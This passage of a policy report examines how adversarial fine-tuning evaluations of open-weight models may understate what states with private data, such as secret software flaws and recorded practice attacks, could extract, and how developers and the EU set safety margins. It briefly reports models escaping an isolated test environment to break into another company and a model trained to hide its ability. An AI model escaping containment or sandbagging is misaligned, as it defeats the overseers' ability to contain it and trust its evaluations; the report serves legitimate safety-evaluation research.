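Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its methods as outside reviewers. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, although the table in METR's October 2025 review adds up to eight.

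METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days "with obtainable data", so METR could not examine what an attacker could do with data that OpenAI was unable to obtain.

One urgent recommendation was to train on biology data that more closely resembled the test on published procedures. This test mattered a great deal to whether a model would count as High, because o3 had not reached expert level on it. OpenAI added the synthetic troubleshooting data in response. Even after training on data of roughly the right kind, the model still fell short of the experts.

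The synthetic examples came from o3, which was itself below expert level on this test, and they reflect the problems o3 could invent. A laboratory's own records show which problems actually occurred and how people solved them. Training on such records could still improve a model, and OpenAI's result does not show by how much.

METR also asked OpenAI to state what it assumed about low-resource attackers' computing power, expertise and access to data. OpenAI responded by describing an attacker who can "collect in-domain data for harmful capabilities", and METR counts the recommendation as implemented. In that description, OpenAI doesn't specify whether the attacker has private records or how much time and money the attacker spends collecting data, so readers who accept it could still disagree about whether OpenAI's data was good enough.

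METR says that OpenAI did not ask it to consider, as part of its review, whether gpt-oss would be dangerous if someone with more resources increased the model's capabilities, deliberately or by accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might not intend any harm, but its private research data could make the model more useful to people who do.

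The remaining dispute was over the threshold for classifying a model as High. METR asked OpenAI to set clear criteria and justify them, and considers this urgent recommendation only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Without them, an outsider cannot work out how large g would have to be to take gpt-oss past the High threshold.

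METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval. METR says its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. The review is useful evidence that outsiders examined the method and that OpenAI made changes as a result, but it is not an independent estimate of what a state could do with the model.

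In the model card, OpenAI describes the security scores as probably lower bounds on the model's ability, because better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially. "Worst case" in the paper's title therefore means the worst that OpenAI managed to produce with the data and time it had.

### Tests of later open-weight models

By 2026, at least one other developer of open-weight models had endorsed the approach. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, produced the framework by Tse and colleagues jointly with Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation. Tse and colleagues call worst-case evaluation with adversarial fine-tuning a "necessary step" before releasing weights. They also want developers to assess what an actor with ample resources, including proprietary data, could get out of the model.

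This is a more demanding standard than the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss, but it is hard to apply. Tse and colleagues recommend simulated attacks and audits with full access to the model, neither of which gives an evaluator the attacker's data. They describe simulated attacks as a way to get tighter upper bounds on what a model can do, but a score after fine-tuning is still a lower bound, since someone with better data might get a higher one.

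As an example of a careful release, Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, then more people gained access, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues do not say whether these evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning. Releasing the model in stages would at least have allowed partners to contribute data and find problems while Z.ai could still withhold the weights.

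Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and based its assessment of the model largely on comparisons with other models. The model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, reports scores on six chemistry and biology benchmarks and mentions further tests on the obstacles that real attackers face. It does not mention adversarial fine-tuning. For cybersecurity, Meta inferred that the risk was moderate or lower because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, a larger Meta model with that rating.

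Muse Glimmer scored lower than Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, on all six benchmarks, by about 2 to 17 percentage points. An attacker who could run either model would probably choose Kimi K3, and could fine-tune it on the same private data. This supports Meta's view that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible. The argument is weaker for an attacker who lacks the hardware to run a larger model, since Meta designed Muse Glimmer to run on consumer machines.

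The inference about cybersecurity assumes that a larger model's rating also covers every fine-tuned version of a smaller one. This may not hold, because a small model trained for one purpose can sometimes outperform a larger general model at it. The gpt-oss result suggests that such training may not improve cybersecurity capabilities much, but it comes from a different model and from public exercises.

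Releasing a stronger model would make fine-tuning tests more important. Meta judged in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that Muse Spark's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the company's "high risk" category before safeguards. It then announced plans to release the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). Anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, and safeguards that run on the developer's servers do not come with the weights. Before such a release, a developer would need to know what the model can do without its refusals or those safeguards.

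Government tests can have the same limitation as a developer's ordinary benchmarks. AISI's July 2026 cyber comparison, for example, does not give worst-case estimates because AISI did not try to elicit the open-weight models' full abilities.

Outside researchers can run their own fine-tuning tests once a model's weights are public, as Black and colleagues did with Evo 2. *TamperBench* provides a common set of tools for language models and tests 21 of them, including some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It tries many training settings for each attack on each model, which reduces the risk that a model appears safe because of one badly chosen setting. Its main purpose is to compare how well safeguards withstand tampering. A model whose safeguards fail easily may still lack the knowledge to be dangerous, and an evaluator would need suitable training data to find out how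 much it could learn.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, found large differences in developers' safety practices and no commonly adopted standards. Two developers could both report a fine-tuning test even if one had trained on a few public question sets and the other on years of expert records. Wallace and colleagues described the kinds of data they used and named an important kind they lacked, so readers can judge which attackers the result covers.

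## What is known about the private data of states and companies

Private data can make an evaluation misleading only if a threat actor has the data, trains a model on it and gets a more capable model as a result. There is strong evidence that governments and their contractors hold data that evaluators lack, but much less that anyone has trained a model on it. None of the public cases described here includes a measurement of what such training added.

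### Software flaws that the US government keeps secret

Zero-days, the unreported flaws missing from OpenAI's training data for gpt-oss, are the best-documented kind of private data. A US agency that finds one can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for its own hacking operations. Since 2010 the government has had a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it kept secret until 2014. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the process. The agency submits a description of the flaw and recommends disclosing or withholding it. Other agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, have five days to respond, and a review board votes if they cannot agree. If the board decides to withhold the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

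The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to software makers or the public in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were first submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had previously decided to keep secret. The 10 reversals officially confirm that the government had a stock of secret flaws, but the appendix does not give its size.

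The government has said in the past that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that rate held in 2023, 39 disclosures would imply about four decisions to withhold. Zero Day cites a 2017 study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that one set of secret vulnerabilities generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported or accidentally removed them. Four new flaws a year, each lasting seven years, would give a rough estimate of 30 flaws in the government's collection. But the board disclosed ten withheld flaws in 2023, a third of that estimate, so either the year was unusual or the collection was larger.

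The estimate also leaves out flaws that never go through the review. Agencies don't have to submit flaws that they buy under a nondisclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. These exempt flaws could easily outnumber the rest, but the report that gives Congress their number is classified.

The exemption for purchases also shows that some of this data is less exclusive than it seems. Sellers ask for nondisclosure agreements so they can sell the same flaw to other customers. An evaluator with enough money could in principle be one of those customers, though it would be paying for a flaw that other buyers could still use.

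### China's reporting rule

Chinese law requires companies that do business in China to report security flaws in their own products, or in products they use, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. According to Mok (2021), three government bodies issued the rule, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, on 12 July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September.

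In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced where the reports go. The ministry must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national response team for computer emergencies. Organisations with access to CNCERT/CC's vulnerability database include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. A company's bug report can therefore reach people who break into foreign networks. It is unknown how many do, because only Chinese nationals can access the ministry's platform.

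The Ministry of State Security also runs its own vulnerability database, which had 151 member companies in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for all members and calculated that the ministry receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. This assumes that every company meets its quota, which outsiders cannot check because the database credits its published entries to public sources and never to member companies.

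The evidence that the ministry uses such reports for hacking is older and more direct. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that the database had published some serious flaws unusually late, and inferred that the ministry had probably been passing them to its hackers in the meantime. The ministry then removed the historical data from its website. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the ministry exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. Microsoft observed Chinese groups using more zero-days after the 2021 rule and thought the rule was a likely cause, though Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

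The American figure of 39 and the Chinese figure of 1,955 are not comparable, because the first is the number of flaws the US government disclosed in a year and the second is the minimum number the Chinese government should have received.

China's rule may widen the data gap by giving the government more data and the public less. It forbids researchers to publish code that shows how to exploit a flaw, and in most cases to publish anything about the flaw before a patch exists. CNCERT/CC's database used to publish a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year, but in 2022 it published ten. Chinese researchers were probably still finding as many as before, in which case the government was receiving examples of a kind that evaluators elsewhere could once have downloaded.

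### What a collection of flaws could add to a model

Flaws lose their value quickly once someone reports them to the software's maker. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate of nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019. RAND's seven-year figure applies to flaws that nobody had reported. If a state trained a model on this month's submissions, many of them might be useless by deployment, whereas it could update a searchable list every day. Only flaws that stay secret for years would be worth training into a model, and there may be few of those.

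Old flaws could still teach a model what vulnerable code looks like, but many of these are already public. Google Cloud observed threat actors experimenting with a collection of more than 85,000 real cases that the Chinese platform WooYun gathered between 2010 and 2016. The Ministry of State Security would need over 40 years to collect as many at 1,955 flaws a year. The state's flaws are newer and some are still open to attack, but an evaluator is unlikely to run out of public examples.

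The attackers in Google's account gave the model a condensed version of the collection to consult while it worked, packaged as a tool for a commercial coding assistant. They did not fine-tune anything. The collection was on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, so an evaluator could test a model with the same material. The case is good evidence that attackers expect past examples to help, but it does not show whether they did. An evaluator could find that out in a few days.

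An attacker also needs to know more than the flaws themselves. A bug report may identify the faulty code and its effect without recording how the researcher found the flaw or how an intruder would use it against a particular target. Records of complete operations would probably be more useful for training a model to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

### Recorded practice attacks

Leaked documents suggest that at least one Chinese contractor has built a system for producing such records. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure* describes Expedition Cloud, a cyber range built by the security company CyberPeace. Its templates imitate power, energy transmission and transport networks in countries around the South China Sea and Indochina. One team explores the copied network and another attacks it.

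The platform logs network traffic, system activity and the operators' decisions in enough detail for analysts to replay an entire exercise. They can then compare teams, or repeated attempts by the same team, to see which methods work best. The documents treat these logs as the main product of an exercise, ahead of any skill the operators gain.

Logs like these would make unusually good demonstrations because they record each step of an attack on a realistic network and whether it succeeded. An evaluator could hire experts to attack a simulated network and log their work in the same way, but it would have more trouble getting the information about foreign networks needed to make the simulation realistic.

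The number of completed exercises is not public, so the archive could contain thousands of attacks or hardly any. It is also unclear how often anyone defended the copied networks. The Record found no specified role for defenders in the operations against these networks, but *Critical strike*, NetAskari's earlier analysis of the same leak, mentions a design diagram that lists confrontations between attacking and defending teams among the platform's uses. If most exercises had no defenders, a model trained on the logs would learn little about avoiding detection or recovering from it.

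The two accounts also differ about the customer. NetAskari identifies it as the Ministry of Public Security, partly because the files include contact details for members of one of the ministry's research departments. The Record reports that the documents do not name the authority that commissioned the platform, and that CyberPeace may have sold it to several authorities. Both attribute the project to the Chinese state, and independent experts told The Record they were highly confident that the files were authentic.

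None of this shows that anyone trained a model. Dakota Cary, co-author of the Atlantic Council study, told The Record that the ultimate goal is to automate attacks. Allar Vallaots, who helps run an Estonian cyber range used in NATO exercises, thinks that detailed measurements of attacks could let an AI system find better routes through a network and eventually act alone. These are informed guesses about what the logs are for. The design that NetAskari describes dates from around 2021, before ChatGPT, when such logs could have been kept just to compare human teams. But a state that kept them for that purpose could now fine-tune a model on them.

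### Stolen information and the companies that sell it

Contractors hold other kinds of private data. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* describes internal files from the Beijing security company Knownsec, which include very large datasets about infrastructure. Minval Politika's *WSJ*, a Russian-language summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation from September 2026, describes a Chinese company, ZRON, that offers confidential data apparently taken from foreign governments' email systems. The material includes Russian diplomatic correspondence and the minutes of a meeting in the office of Pakistan's prime minister.

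Besides passing on the documents, ZRON sells a dashboard that sorts, combines and analyses them. According to the investigation, AI-based systems for this work are a selling point among competing hacking companies. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers also use AI platforms to analyse stolen information.

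In these cases, attackers use the AI model to read the private data. An analyst who wants to know what a foreign minister wrote last week needs the email itself, and a model that can search an archive will find it more reliably than one trained on the archive. Most stolen correspondence would also make poor training data for attacks, because it contains no examples of how to carry one out. An evaluator can estimate how much a model would help attackers read stolen documents without having those documents, by testing how well it searches and summarises a harmless archive of similar size.

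### Models trained by military researchers

The best-known case of fine-tuning is ChatBIT. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, describes a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which are under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 13B for dialogue and question answering on military subjects. They intended it for gathering intelligence and informing operational decisions.

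The researchers used about 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and doubted that it achieved much. The comparison is a little unfair, because those tokens are used for pretraining, and fine-tuning can work with far less data. By the standard of the experiments on hidden abilities, 100,000 records is quite a lot. How useful the records were depends on what they contained, and Reuters does not say whether any were secret.

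According to the paper, ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but the researchers did not explain how they defined performance, which makes the result hard to interpret. They also did not say whether the model had entered service, and Reuters could not confirm its abilities.

Even if the claim is accurate, it does not measure g, because the comparison is with unrelated models, which differ in more than their data.

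ChatBIT shows that researchers working for a military will fine-tune a foreign open-weight model on specialised data, regardless of its licence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised, but it had little means of enforcing the terms once the weights were public. Reuters also found a paper by two researchers at a state-owned aircraft manufacturer who used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare, and another paper on Llama's use in policing.

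Recorded Future (2025) discusses a Chinese defence contractor that claims to have supplied the military with an intelligence model based on DeepSeek, a family of Chinese open-weight models. The contractor has a commercial interest in making this claim. The model is for open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, so even if the contractor did fine-tune it, it may not have used private data.

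All these systems answer questions or support analysts and planners. A state could use the same method to train a model for attacks, and would have good reason not to publish a paper about it. The published cases are therefore better evidence of willingness and technical ability than of danger.

### Nuclear secrets

States with nuclear weapons have classified their most valuable data, such as weapon designs and test results, for decades, so no private developer can lawfully collect it for an evaluation without a government's help. The gap between what states hold and what developers can use is probably wider for nuclear weapons than in any other field.

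Private data may also matter less for nuclear weapons. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that AI cannot give anyone enriched uranium, specialised facilities or a functioning weapons programme. It cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that models may still lower the barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear plants, for example by passing on specialised knowledge.

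The states that Allison and Herzog have in mind mostly lack the classified archives, which are held by states that already have the weapons. Private data would become a serious concern if a nuclear-armed state trained a model on its records and gave it to an ally, or if someone stole the model. A trained model could be easier to hand over than a team of retired weapons scientists. It could also answer questions its makers never thought to write down, though some answers might be wrong and the recipient would find it hard to tell which.

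### Tests with a government's own data

A government can answer part of the objection by running the tests itself. It has some of the data that developers lack, staff cleared to see it, and computers approved for classified work. Goemans and colleagues suggest involving national authorities for a similar reason.

There are two ways to use classified data in a test, and they solve different problems. In the first, officials test the model with questions or tasks based on secret knowledge. This can show whether the model has already worked out something that the government considers dangerous but a developer could not recognise. It makes the test more realistic but doesn't change the model's training data, so the result is still S(M, D_E), the score after training on the evaluator's data.

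In the second kind of test, officials fine-tune a copy of the model on the secret records and then test it. Only this kind measures what private data adds. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of classified tasks as supplied, 35% after training on the best public material, and 50% after training on the government's records. The first kind of test would give only the 30% figure, while the second would show that private data raised the score by 15 percentage points more than public data did. A developer could use that difference to decide how far below the threshold a score should be. A report that a government has "tested the model with classified data" could refer to either kind of test.

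Fine-tuning a model this way creates problems that asking it questions does not. The developer must give the government the weights or some other means of training the model. The trained model may be able to reproduce secrets, so officials have to guard it as closely as the records themselves. If the training works, they will also have created the kind of dangerous model they were worried about. CSIS discusses an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into another company, Hugging Face. A model trained on a state's own attack records would need much stronger isolation than that.

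CSIS adds that safe tests cannot fully reproduce classified networks or military systems, and that after such failures of containment they should not try to. It recommends that CAISI work with the defence and energy departments and the national laboratories on tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. For a state, both conditions would have to include the state's own data. Otherwise the test would treat a well-equipped intelligence service as a large group of experts with internet access.

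A government's data is still only a substitute for an adversary's. American records cover how American operators work and which systems they attack, and Chinese records may be better in some areas and worse in others. The substitution is reasonable if the two sets of records are of roughly similar quality, which a government can judge better than any company.

The larger difficulty is that outsiders could not check the result. If a government announced that a model had passed, they would not know which records the officials used, whether they fine-tuned the model, or how close it came to the limit. Publishing those details could reveal what the government knows. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is not an encouraging precedent. The law requires a public appendix stating how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those were later patched. The 2023 appendix gives only the first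 number, because the intelligence agencies do not collect the second. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, told Zero Day that for the first three years the process did not work as its charter required.

Governments also have mixed motives, because the agencies with the most relevant data are often the ones that use it for attacks. These agencies may not want an evaluator or a foreign-owned developer to learn what a model can do with that data.

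Data that is no longer secret would avoid some of these problems. Each year the review board discloses flaws that it had kept secret for at least a year, and in 2023 it disclosed ten. Once the makers have patched these flaws, a government could publish the agencies' notes on how they found and used each one. Researchers could then take a model trained before the disclosure, fine-tune one copy on some of the notes and another on an equal number of ordinary public reports, and test both on the remaining flaws. Ten cases a year would give only a rough answer, but anyone could check it.

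### What the lack of public evidence can mean

The ChatBIT paper and the leaked files do not show a state gaining a dangerous capability by training a model on private data. This is reassuring only to the extent that outsiders would have noticed if one had.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a state has already done it successfully. If success would have left public evidence with a probability of only 10%, then finding none lowers the estimate from 40% to about 38%:

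0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6) ≈ 0.38

Suppose the initial estimate that a secret project has succeeded is 40%, a figure invented for illustration. If success would have left public evidence with a probability of 80%, the lack of such evidence would lower the estimate to about 12%. The lack of evidence is informative only to the extent that such a project would be hard to hide.

A state could probably hide its fine-tuning easily, because it could train an open-weight model on a computer with no internet connection. The outside world learned about Expedition Cloud years after the design work, because malware had infected a developer's computer and copied his files to an unprotected server. The US government kept even the existence of its review process secret for four years.

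Public evidence is also skewed towards uses that model providers can observe. A company that runs a commercial model can see what its customers type, so it can catch hackers who ask for help or load a collection of old software flaws into a prompt, but it cannot see what a state does with downloaded weights. Reports based on these companies' observations will therefore contain many cases of prompting and almost none of private fine-tuning, however common private fine-tuning is.

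Secrecy is not evidence of success either. A state would also keep quiet if it had tried and failed, or if it had never tried because a searchable archive and a good commercial model already met its needs. OpenAI tried to improve gpt-oss with demonstrations of security work and failed, and a state with better demonstrations might well have failed too.

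## Setting capability thresholds low enough to allow for the gap

A state could fine-tune a model on secret records without anyone outside noticing, so a developer that waited for proof might act too late. Goemans and colleagues suggest allowing for this in advance. If the developer sets its capability threshold well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, a model that scores below the threshold is still not dangerous even if the test somewhat underestimates its capability.

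Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of d and the developer acts at d − m, where m is the safety margin. The margin is wide enough if m is at least g, the gain in score from the attacker's better data. Goemans and colleagues call for "sufficiently conservative" thresholds but don't specify how large the margin should be.

They offer the same remedy for attackers who keep improvements in their tools and prompts to themselves. One margin may then have to cover both secret tools and secret data. If each would add eight points, a ten-point margin is enough against an attacker who has only one of them but not against an attacker who has both, as a well-resourced state easily could.

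### Where to put the margin

The simplest course is to lower the capability threshold. A developer that believes danger begins at 50% could require full safeguards from 40%. Nobody would then have to argue about whether a model that scores 43% is dangerous, but some harmless models would get expensive protection.

An alert threshold is less burdensome than a lower capability threshold because it only triggers a closer look. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. If a model reaches one, OpenAI may order further work, such as laboratory studies or testing by human experts, before deciding whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to a Critical Capability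 Level, its name for a capability threshold, and plans a response.

This helps with private data only if the closer look can find what the original test missed, and a second round of fine-tuning on the same public exercises can't. Google DeepMind may update the alert threshold as part of its response if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable. If it raised the threshold based on tests with the same limited data, it would be giving up the margin by relying on the evidence the margin was meant to correct for.

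A developer can also treat a threshold as crossed unless it can rule this out. OpenAI describes doing so "out of an abundance of caution" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to set a number in advance, which is useful when the tests are poor. Taken literally, however, the rule would require treating nearly every model as over the threshold, because no evaluator can rule out that some state has an extraordinary dataset. The developer still has to decide which datasets are plausible enough to worry about, which is much the same decision as choosing m.

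### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model becomes dangerous when it can solve 50% of a set of tasks, and it solves 32% after training on the evaluator's data. Its failure rate falls as the amount of effective data grows, in proportion to that amount raised to the power −0.1. Effective data means data counted by its worth to the model. An attacker has ten times the evaluator's effective data if the evaluator would need ten times as much of its own data to get the same score. Writing k for this multiple and β for the exponent, here 0.1:

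attacker's failure rate = evaluator's failure rate × k^(−β)

The evaluator's model fails 68% of the tasks. If the attacker has ten times the effective data, the failure rate is multiplied by about 0.79 and falls to 54%. The attacker's model then solves 46% of the tasks, which is below the 50% at which it becomes dangerous. With a hundred times the data, the failure rate is multiplied by about 0.63, and the attacker's model solves 57%. It would reach the 50% threshold with about 22 times the data.

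The developer can work backwards from the danger level d to find the highest score that is still safe:

alert threshold = 1 − (1 − d) × k^β

The alert threshold must be about 37% if the attacker has ten times the effective data, and about 21% if the attacker has a hundred times as much. The model's 32% is below the first threshold but above the second.

The exponent matters just as much as the amount of data:

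| Exponent β | Alert threshold if the attacker has 10 times the data | Alert threshold if the attacker has 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.10 | 37% | 21% |
| 0.15 | 29% | Below 1% |
| 0.20 | 21% | None |

"None" means that even a model that solved nothing in the evaluation could score above 50% after the attacker fine-tunes it. Nobody has measured this exponent for private data, and at a hundredfold advantage, whether any alert threshold would work depends on whether the exponent is 0.1 or 0.2.

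The formula is unreliable for very weak models. With an exponent of 0.1, it predicts that ten times the data would raise a model's score from 0% to 21%. That gain seems unlikely when a model lacks the general skills for a task, as gpt-oss did in OpenAI's security tests.

The formula can also understate the attacker's advantage, because it assumes that enough of the evaluator's data could replace the attacker's. If the evaluator's data lacks the relevant information altogether, as in some of the Evo 2 experiments, no value of k describes the difference, and the margin has to be wider than the formula gives.

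### Estimating the gain

An evaluator can measure the exponent for its own data by fine-tuning copies of a model on different amounts of that data and plotting the failure rate against the amount, both on logarithmic scales. If the formula holds, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of −β. Suppose copies trained on 250, 500 and 1,000 demonstrations solve 22%, 27% and 32% of the tasks. Each doubling of the data cuts the failure rate by about 7%, so the exponent is about 0.1.

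Measuring the slope well takes a large test. If each copy attempts 100 separate tasks, these scores are consistent with any exponent from zero to a little over 0.2. For an attacker with ten times the data, the alert threshold could then be anywhere from below 20% to 50%. With 1,600 tasks for each copy, the exponent's range narrows to about 0.07 to 0.13, and the alert threshold's to 33% to 41%. Few evaluators have that many realistic tasks. Giving every copy the same tasks would help, because no copy could then get an easier set by luck.

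METR recommends a similar forecast in a template for developers that do not yet have a full safety framework. The developer sets conservatively low thresholds on public benchmarks and fits scaling laws to predict how much training compute its models would need to exceed them. METR's forecast is about the developer's own future models, but an evaluator could predict in the same way how much fine-tuning data a model would need to exceed a threshold.

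Plots can also show how much data quality matters. An evaluator could draw one curve for public exercises and another for demonstrations written by paid experts. If 100 expert demonstrations improved the score as much as 1,000 public ones, each expert demonstration would be worth ten public ones. A state with 10,000 records of that quality would then have the equivalent of 100,000 public demonstrations, 100 times as many as an evaluator with 1,000. The number of records is a guess, but an intelligence official could estimate it more easily than a gain in percentage points. The result could still be too low, because a state's records may be better than the experts' work.

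Repeating the training shows how much of a difference in scores comes from luck. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned one model several times on the same few answers, the results varied widely. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of five points, the best of ten runs will average almost eight points above the mean. An attacker who can train ten times gets that gain without better data. The evaluator can also train ten times and measure the gain by testing the best copy on fresh tasks, so the margin doesn't need to allow for it.

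None of these methods reveals the true value of g, but a developer can state how large g would have to be to make its conclusion wrong. In the worked example this is 18 points, whatever the exponent. Readers can compare that with gains in other experiments. OpenAI's extra methods, including better demonstrations, each added no more than four points to gpt-oss's security scores, and *Cyber-Zero*'s simulated transcripts added up to 13.1 points to other models' scores. A single demonstration added about 35 points for Oak, the model that researchers had trained to hide its ability. A margin of 18 points would have covered the first two gains but not the third. The comparison is rough because the tests were different, but it gives critics a specific figure to dispute.

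Officials with access to secret records could make a better estimate by fine-tuning a model on them. Goemans and colleagues also suggest that developers could attach probabilities to the claims in a safety case, which they currently treat as true or false. A developer might then say it is 90% confident that g is below 18 points, and a regulator could decide whether a 10% chance of being wrong is acceptable.

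### What developers and the EU have promised

Under OpenAI's policy, evaluations should approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. The company uses the model's strongest settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model work through a task in steps). If the adversary is a state with a private archive, this standard ought to include what the state could do with that archive.

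OpenAI adjusts its testing effort to the access it expects attackers to have. For example, it would fine-tune a model before releasing the weights. A thief who copies a closed model's weights could also fine-tune it. OpenAI addresses theft through its security controls, so a test of a closed model might not include the training that a state with stolen weights would do first.

OpenAI describes any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and commits to accounting for this uncertainty. In its governance framework, it promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they will be. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar point about an earlier version of OpenAI's policy in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He argues that no tester can draw as much out of a model as the internet will after release, and that developers must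 set their thresholds accordingly. However, a developer can learn how large its past errors were from what the internet discovers, because those discoveries usually become public, but it could not learn this from results that a state kept private.

Google DeepMind comes closest to stating the problem. It says in its framework that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, so evaluations must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into that than it does. However, this reasoning is about effort, and a state could have spent decades collecting records before the model existed.

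The first version of Google DeepMind's framework described a safety buffer to cover the time between rounds of evaluation, during which a model might improve. The 2026 version still defines alert thresholds by whether a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and the company may adjust them if progress speeds up. Such a buffer can't also cover an attacker's private data unless it is wider than progress alone requires. For example, if a model is likely to gain ten points before the next test and an attacker's data could add another ten, the buffer needs to be twenty points.

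The 2026 version also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which apply to lesser but still significant harms. Google DeepMind has set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for AI research and misalignment. They bring in some protection earlier, which would limit the damage from underestimating a model's capabilities, though they are not margins for error. The company has not set one for cyber attacks, the field with the strongest public evidence that states hold useful private data.

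The EU has the most explicit provision on under-elicitation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that developers of the most capable models can adopt to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign must apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation, improvements in the model after the assessment, and the chance that someone will bypass the safeguards. Developers must also at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario.

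If one of those actors is a state with secret records, no private company can match it completely. The company then has to match what it can and keep a margin that covers what it couldn't reproduce. Samwald and colleagues don't say this outright. Their examples of elicitation include fine-tuning, tools and more computing power, but not the quality of the training data, so a company could argue that it had matched a state's methods without considering the state's data.

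The Code suggests that a developer could base the size of the margin on the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The developer could check how far the best later results for its older models exceeded its own first scores, and use the larger differences as a guide. This is a sensible way to allow for gains from public methods, but the developer could not use it to estimate g, because the record would not include results from secret fine-tuning.

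Before they put a model on the market, signatories must report to the European AI Office the details of their margins and the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. An official could therefore ask why a developer had chosen five points rather than fifteen. The Code also lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of tests, so it allows for subjects on which the real data is secret. But such a test doesn't measure what training on the classified material would add.

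METR has published a template to help developers write a framework that follows the Code. Its sample wording refers to "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty", which a developer could adopt without choosing a number.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about their testing with the Code's requirements. The reported measures include looser token limits in cyber evaluations and counting several attempts at a question in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. More attempts and more computing power help a model use what it has already learned, so neither can replace data it has never seen.

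Anthropic has changed its approach the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy defined capability levels and the protection each would require. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put that protection in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, it replaced the policy with a substantially different version. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for Risk Reports, a roadmap for safety work and outside review. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request external reviews of the Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. A reviewer could ask Anthropic directly how it had allowed for a state's private data, but would have to think of the question.

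OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code all call for some allowance for error, but none specifies how large it should be or how much of it is for private data. A developer could satisfy the wording of any of them with a margin far too small to cover the extra capability an attacker would gain by fine-tuning on a private archive.

### Precautionary decisions at OpenAI

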